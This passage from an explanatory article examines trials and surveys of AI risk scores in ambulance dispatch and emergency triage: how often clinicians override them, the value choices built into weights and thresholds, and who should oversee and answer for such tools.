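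In each of 1,245 such situations, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see which patient had the highest risk score. After conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher could send the ambulance to any of the patients. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the ambulance turned out to have the highest or joint-highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a measure of illness based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing.

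| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| Always following the score (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers who saw the score followed it 80.9 per cent of the time, overriding it in about 126 of 660 situations. Following it every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices, though some overrides must have helped.

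The screen also displayed the program's confidence, in red for high and orange for low. Reporting uncertainty is one of the remedies that Kim's review recommends. The program's first choice was correct in 78.5 per cent of high-confidence cases and 67.4 per cent of low-confidence cases, yet dispatchers followed both kinds of recommendation almost equally often (81.7 and 80.3 per cent). If they had always accepted the high-confidence recommendations and otherwise acted as they did, their accuracy would have been 71.8 per cent, nearly as good as following every recommendation. Almost all the loss of accuracy came from overriding high-confidence recommendations. In low-confidence cases, the dispatchers' own choices were about as good as the program's.

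Judging the dispatchers by NEWS may have favoured the program, because the researchers had weighted its four predicted outcomes to make the combined score behave like NEWS. A dispatcher who had good reason to send the ambulance to a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs could still be counted as wrong. The main result is only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.00 to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues admit that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early, partly because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

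An earlier trial by Blomberg and colleagues found that an AI alert for cardiac arrest had no effect at dispatch centres, and the researchers attributed this to nurses not following it. Ignoring software can be as much of a problem as trusting it. Such trials are rare, and *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review from September 2026, found only one randomised trial among five studies of dispatch support.

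Adding human judgement brought no benefit in forecasting admissions either. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared a model with more than 500 triage nurses at seven hospitals, over nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. A summary on the medical reference site epocrates gives the nurses' accuracy as 81.6 per cent and the model's as 85.4, with no improvement when the researchers combined the two. Judging by the nurses' figures, about one patient in five needed admission, so predicting that nobody would need it would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The nurses correctly predicted about 65 per cent of admissions and the model about 71 per cent. The model's advantage was modest, and the study did not test what nurses would do if they saw its forecast.

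Whether overriding a program helps also depends on which program the hospital buys. In the study of children's triage, ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' triage level 76 per cent of the time, nurses 53 per cent and Grok 3 47 per cent. Nurses who always deferred to the program would have agreed with physicians more often with ChatGPT 4o but less often with Grok 3, though both models are now out of date.

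### A small survey on who should be responsible

In a University of Miami pilot survey, researchers asked about computer systems that predict patients' outcomes and help allocate resources. They invited 124 people, mostly in medicine and information technology, and 40 responded. Only about 26 answered each question, and most respondents had never used such a system.

The respondents strongly favoured supervision. Of the 26 who answered, 22 gave the lowest possible rating to the idea that these systems need no oversight, and all 26 wanted hospitals to evaluate them before use and again during use. Sixteen thought patients should be told about decision support but need not consent to it.

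When asked who should be legally responsible, 21 of 26 respondents rated individual clinicians as important or very important, and the same number did so for hospital administrators. But only five gave clinicians the top rating, compared with 11 for administrators. Only two of 25 agreed that most clinicians are well informed about medical computing tools, so many respondents wanted to hold clinicians responsible for tools they thought clinicians did not understand well.

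With so few answers, these results are suggestive at best. Even if the 26 had been a random sample, 22 out of 26 would be compatible with a true share of about 65 to 96 per cent. None of the published questions covered whether clinicians should be able to override a recommendation.

### Four questions for a delegated step

Calling one task bedside assessment and another system-wide allocation does not settle which of them software can safely do. The evidence suggests four questions to ask about any step that a hospital wants to delegate:

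1. **Can somebody find an error in time?** The radiologists approved many wrong suggestions, so approval is a poor check by itself. There has to be another way to discover the mistake while the patient can still benefit.
2. **Can somebody reverse it?** An ambulance can turn round, and a planner can revise a forecast, but a patient who has died waiting is beyond help.
3. **Does it contain a value choice?** If so, greater accuracy will not justify the step, and someone with the authority to make that choice has to make it openly.
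4. **Can the clinician reject it without penalty?** A right to override means little if using it costs time the clinician does not have or exposes her to blame.

### Applying them to the severity score

A nurse can find some errors in a severity score within minutes, for example by repeating a blood pressure reading that somebody typed wrongly. An out-of-date score is harder to notice. If staff enter new measurements every eight hours and a patient can deteriorate at any moment, the score will lag behind her condition by four hours on average. The family in Minas Gerais made a similar complaint, that the score of 6.8 had not risen as test results worsened. The hardest error to find is a correctly calculated score that underestimates the danger for a certain kind of patient. No single case reveals this, so a hospital has to compare scores with outcomes across many patients, including those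 who never got a bed.

Staff can correct a patient's score at any time, but if the bed has already gone to someone else, the patient has to wait for another or staff have to move somebody out of intensive care. Corrections are therefore most useful in the minutes before an allocation, which is a reason to have staff confirm the scores of the leading candidates, and of anyone just below them, whenever a bed opens.

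The score plainly contains value choices. The Swedish program predicts the chances of an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, an urgent drive to hospital, treatment by the crew, and either hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. It weights them 4:2:1:1. Take two invented patients:

| | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal first assessment | 0.30 | 0.15 |
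| Urgent drive to hospital | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Treatment by the crew | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Admission or death | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Total at weights 4:2:1:1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Total at equal weights | 1.1 | 1.45 |

X gets the ambulance under the Swedish weights, and Y gets it under equal ones. The last outcome also counts an admission and a death as equally bad. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, an earlier test of this approach, found that changing the weights affected the scores only mildly. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but the choice of weights can still decide whether a patient like Y gets the ambulance.

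Thresholds raise the same issue. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes an American tool that turns predicted risks into five levels of urgency. Patients go into one of the top two levels if their risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and someone had to decide how high that is. The probability of admission helps to sort the rest, but admission is a questionable measure of need because physicians differ so much in whom they admit. The tool learns from each hospital's records, so it is open to label bias. If the doctors readily admit people with chest pain, it will tend to rate such patients as more urgent.

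Formally, clinicians can reject both scores. The Swedish dispatchers could send the ambulance to anyone, and the American nurses can assign a different level. However, clinicians can still face informal penalties for disagreeing. Kim's review summarises interviews in which emergency physicians worried about the legal risk of having a diagnostic program's output in the patient's record. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments that use an AI triage system. Their willingness to use it was associated with how risky they thought it was and with psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. A survey taken at one time cannot show causation, but this one suggests that hospitals should ask nurses how safe they feel disagreeing with the system, as well as count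 how often they disagree.

Hospitals should still review overrides they don't penalise, because overrides can also do harm. The Swedish researchers could detect such harm only because the system had stored the scores, the choices and the patients' later condition. A hospital that keeps such records can learn which overrides help without punishing anyone for an individual override.

Given these answers, software can calculate a severity score if bedside staff can correct it at once and the hospital regularly checks it against outcomes. People who have authority over rationing and have to defend it in public should set the weights and thresholds. A doctor who thinks her patient's score is wrong should be able to change it on her own judgement, with a brief reason. If she accepts the score but still wants her patient to go first, she should have to persuade someone who can see the rest of the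 queue.
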